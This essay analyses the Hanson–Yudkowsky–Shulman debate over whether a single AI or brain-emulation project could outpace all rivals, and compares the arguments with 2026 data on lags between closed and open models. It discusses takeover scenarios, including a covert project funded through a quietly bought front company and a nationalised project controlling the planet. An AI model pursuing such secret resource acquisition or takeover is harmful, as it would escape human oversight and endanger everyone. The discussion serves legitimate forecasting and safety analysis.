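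The leader would start selling once its emulations cost well below the wages of some profession. Sales would give rivals more chances to learn its secrets, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible, and it would pay for further research. The revenue would arrive slowly because regulators might take months or years to approve emulated workers, and employers would have to reorganise around them. Meanwhile, the second project to get an emulation working might be the first to sell one, and a third might be the first to make one very cheap. A leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson saw no path to a takeover unless a strong world government or a powerful cartel already existed.

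He based this on how earlier leads had arisen. Humans gained a vast lead over other animals because innovations could hardly pass between species. Farmers and industrialists, by contrast, had neighbours who could copy them. In 2011 he attributed roughly half of farming's spread to early farmers taking territory and half to locals who copied them or had children with them.

Yudkowsky commented that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and concluded that most fooms would be slow and that anyone who expected a fast one needed a specific reason.

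### Shulman's answers

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman disputed the assumption that the leader would start to sell. He argued that once emulated engineers are cheaper than human ones, the leader does better by running its own than by hiring outsiders or collaborating with competitors, and could put millions of them to work on the next version.

Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate includes a calculation by Yudkowsky that helps explain why this matters. Suppose a company creates 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from the outside world. If its own researchers become 50 percent more productive, its total progress speeds up by half a percent. If it created half of that progress itself, the same improvement would speed it up by 25 percent. Most companies are close to the first case, which is why they rarely outgrow the world. A project with millions of emulated researchers,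 more than the whole outside field employs, would be closer to the second.

Such a project would still need money, and Shulman suggested ways to earn it without letting an emulation out of the building. Fast emulations could write books, music and computer games, which the project could sell online through a company it had quietly bought. Or the project could secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers.

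He also expected the project's workers to be unusually united. If it scanned a few experts with a common ideology, its millions of workers would all start with the same aims and form a cartel more cohesive than any in history. He developed this idea into the superorganism two years later. Hanson replied that a profit-seeking project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are seldom fanatically loyal. He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

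Shulman thought emulations would overturn the military balance and push wages below what humans need to live, and that any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the firm developing them. He therefore doubted that profit would decide whether one project pulled ahead. A government could give the project a large share of the country's computers and staff it with copies of people it trusted. He imagined emulated researchers running a thousand or even a million times faster than humans, and the government soon controlling the planet.

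Hanson said that these comments read like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt emulations to cut costs, the same reason they adopt most technology. Shulman answered that he wanted treaties backed by inspections because a state that can safely disarm its rivals will tend to do so.

Shulman's argument is stronger for states than for companies. A private project that bought up much of the world's hardware would be hard to hide, while a government could use computers already on its territory. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that Hanson's case doesn't cover countries that start with a large share of the world's research resources and can keep secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The commenter thought four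 years would be a very long time for only one country to have human-level AI.

### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky held a debate at the trading firm Jane Street on 29 June 2011 about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would. He imagined a small team that finds some deep insights and builds an AI able to reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson accepted that machines would one day do most of the world's thinking and that growth might become much faster, but he doubted that one such project could outgrow all the others.

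They disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the basic design that lets a mind learn. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and their ancestors separated from ours only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much new machinery. Yet no chimpanzee does science, so he concluded that a few changes must have made an enormous difference. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as deep as the modern theory of causality, and probably fewer than a hundred.

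Hanson put more weight on content, the huge stock of facts, routines and strategies that a mind has collected. He compared a mind to New York. Planners could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is good mainly thanks to the many people doing particular things in it. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees through culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it.

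Hanson and Yudkowsky both drew on AI researcher Douglas Lenat's work. Lenat's program Eurisko could modify itself, but its progress slowed and then stopped. Lenat concluded that Eurisko knew too little, and he spent many years filling a successor, Cyc, with knowledge. Hanson took Lenat's conclusion as evidence that accumulated knowledge matters for AI progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had the knowledge and hadn't taken off either. Hanson replied that Cyc might not have enough yet.

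The smaller the missing insights are, the less far ahead a team can get by finding some of them first. If a millionfold gain comes from Hanson's twenty insights, each a doubling, a team that finds three before anyone else is eight times as powerful as its rivals. If the gain comes instead from a thousand improvements of 1.4 percent each, three private discoveries put a team only 4 percent ahead. Thirty would put it about 50 percent ahead if its rivals had no private discoveries of their own, but Hanson expected them to have about as many. He also did not count the speed of silicon as an advantage for any one team, because all of them could use it.

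Hanson described one plausible route to a local takeoff, through brain emulation. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If the last missing piece were a good model of how brain cells behave, and computing were already cheap by then, the first team to finish could run huge numbers of emulations while nobody else had any. He thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point.

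Yudkowsky also conceded that a small advantage would not let a company take over a real market, but only because real markets are inefficient. He mentioned Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10 percent faster would soon control the market. Then he cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

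Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The result is also weak evidence about the motion, because 20 fewer people voted the second time and the margin moved by only six votes.

### Traders, loyal copies and redesigned minds

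Each forecast depends on what its author thinks the agents are like. Hanson expects agents that trade and work for whoever pays them, with owners who want revenue, so he thinks ideas will spread even when companies try to keep them secret. He said at Jane Street that a software firm that settles in Silicon Valley accepts that departing staff will take its secrets with them, because it will learn other firms' secrets from the people it hires.

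The loyal copies Shulman described would not want to leave for a rival. He thought motives also decided which secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. The Soviet Union learned a good deal because many of the scientists sympathised with communism, but the project was more successful at keeping its work from the Nazis.

The AI Yudkowsky describes would have little reason to trade, since it most needs a better version of itself and can make that on its own. His objection to treating minds as black boxes therefore matters to whether one project pulls ahead. If redesign brings steep returns, a project does better to use its AI's labour to improve the AI than to sell that labour. If the returns are modest, the project will earn more by selling the labour and buying improvements from others.

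AI models in 2026 combine features of all three. A model can't resign and join a competitor, but the people who train it can. Companies sell access to their models, as Hanson expected, and use them to build the next ones, as Shulman expected.

Language models have also supported parts of both positions in the argument over content and architecture. They are useful largely because they have absorbed a great deal of human knowledge. But they absorbed it through a general learning method, and Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that an AI could "just download it from the Internet". Rivals can download most of the same text, which favours Hanson's position on whether one project pulls ahead.

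### Leads and catch-up in 2026

Several companies are close to the front. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166 points. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

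Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how long the leading developers' abilities stay out of others' hands. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind and still the best open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases started in the same range, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind.

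Other measures give somewhat longer gaps between closed and open models. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Argon is therefore as large in points as the average gap between closed and open models. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the hacking gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

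Public tests may understate how far the followers lag behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

Even with that correction, the lags are close to Hanson's guess of about a year at most. However, nobody has built the emulation he was writing about, and these measures cover only models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician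 used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The leaders are therefore ahead by at least the public gap of three or four months.

Mills also describes a debate, inside the companies and beyond, about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would resemble the leading project Shulman describes, which runs its own researchers instead of selling them, but the motive here is employees' doubt that anyone can control the models once they are public. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". At least two companies have such models, so each still has a competitor.

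Leaders may also gain from having customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company that publishes its weights sees much less of what people do with them. Six days before "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, including that earlier wins make later ones easier.

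Computing power is much more concentrated by country than by company. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Several competing companies share the American chips, so a single leading company is unlikely for now. But an American national project would be very strong, because a government that took over all the country's chips would have about seven times as much computing power as China.

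No government project has replaced the American companies, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. So far this goes against Shulman's forecast of nationalisation. But he expected a government to act when it understood that cheap copies of human-level workers were about to arrive, and American officials may not believe that yet. Yudkowsky took a different view in 2011, when he told the Jane Street audience that, as far as he could tell, what happens when a government tries to develop AI "is nothing".

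### What would favour each side

Hanson still expects the world to speed up together. He has argued more recently that growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. In his view, a small part of the world grows mainly by trading with the rest, so it can't outgrow the rest for long. An opponent could reply that the importance of spreading favors a single large AI system, because a discovery inside it can reach every copy almost at once, while a rival has to wait for a leak.

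Yudkowsky's argument now depends less on who leads. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, a close race offers no protection and only increases the number of projects that might build one.

The best evidence on whether one project pulls ahead would be how catch-up times change as research gets faster. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. By the formula above, closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag didn't change, they could do tasks 21 times as long, which would count against Hanson's view. If the lag also shrank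 to 24 days, the ratio would still be 1.74.

Yudkowsky's version would gain support if a small team with ordinary hardware overtook the large laboratories because of one new idea. Nothing in the 2026 rankings looks like that, since the leaders all have enormous resources. Shulman's version would gain support if a company stopped selling its best models, moved most of its chips to research and kept increasing its lead, or if a government took over such a company.

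If rivals matched today's private models within a few months, that would support Hanson's view, and more strongly if they did it without stealing the weights. A long delay in releasing those models wouldn't by itself count against him, because several companies might each be holding back a model they can't control. Sales of the best models would then stop, but no single project would have pulled ahead.
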